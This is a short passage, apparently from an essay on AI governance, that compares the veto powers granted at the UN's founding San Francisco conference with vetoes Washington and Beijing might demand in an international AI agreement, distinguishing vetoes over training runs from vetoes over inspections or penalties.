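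The San Francisco conference also shows that powerful countries can demand special rights in return for taking part. The United States, the Soviet Union and the other major victors insisted on a veto in the Security Council, and smaller countries accepted it because the alternative was no United Nations. Washington and Beijing would probably make a similar demand about AI. A veto over new training runs would do little harm, since it would let either of them stop a dangerous project, but a veto over inspections or penalties would let each of them protect its own dangerous projects.
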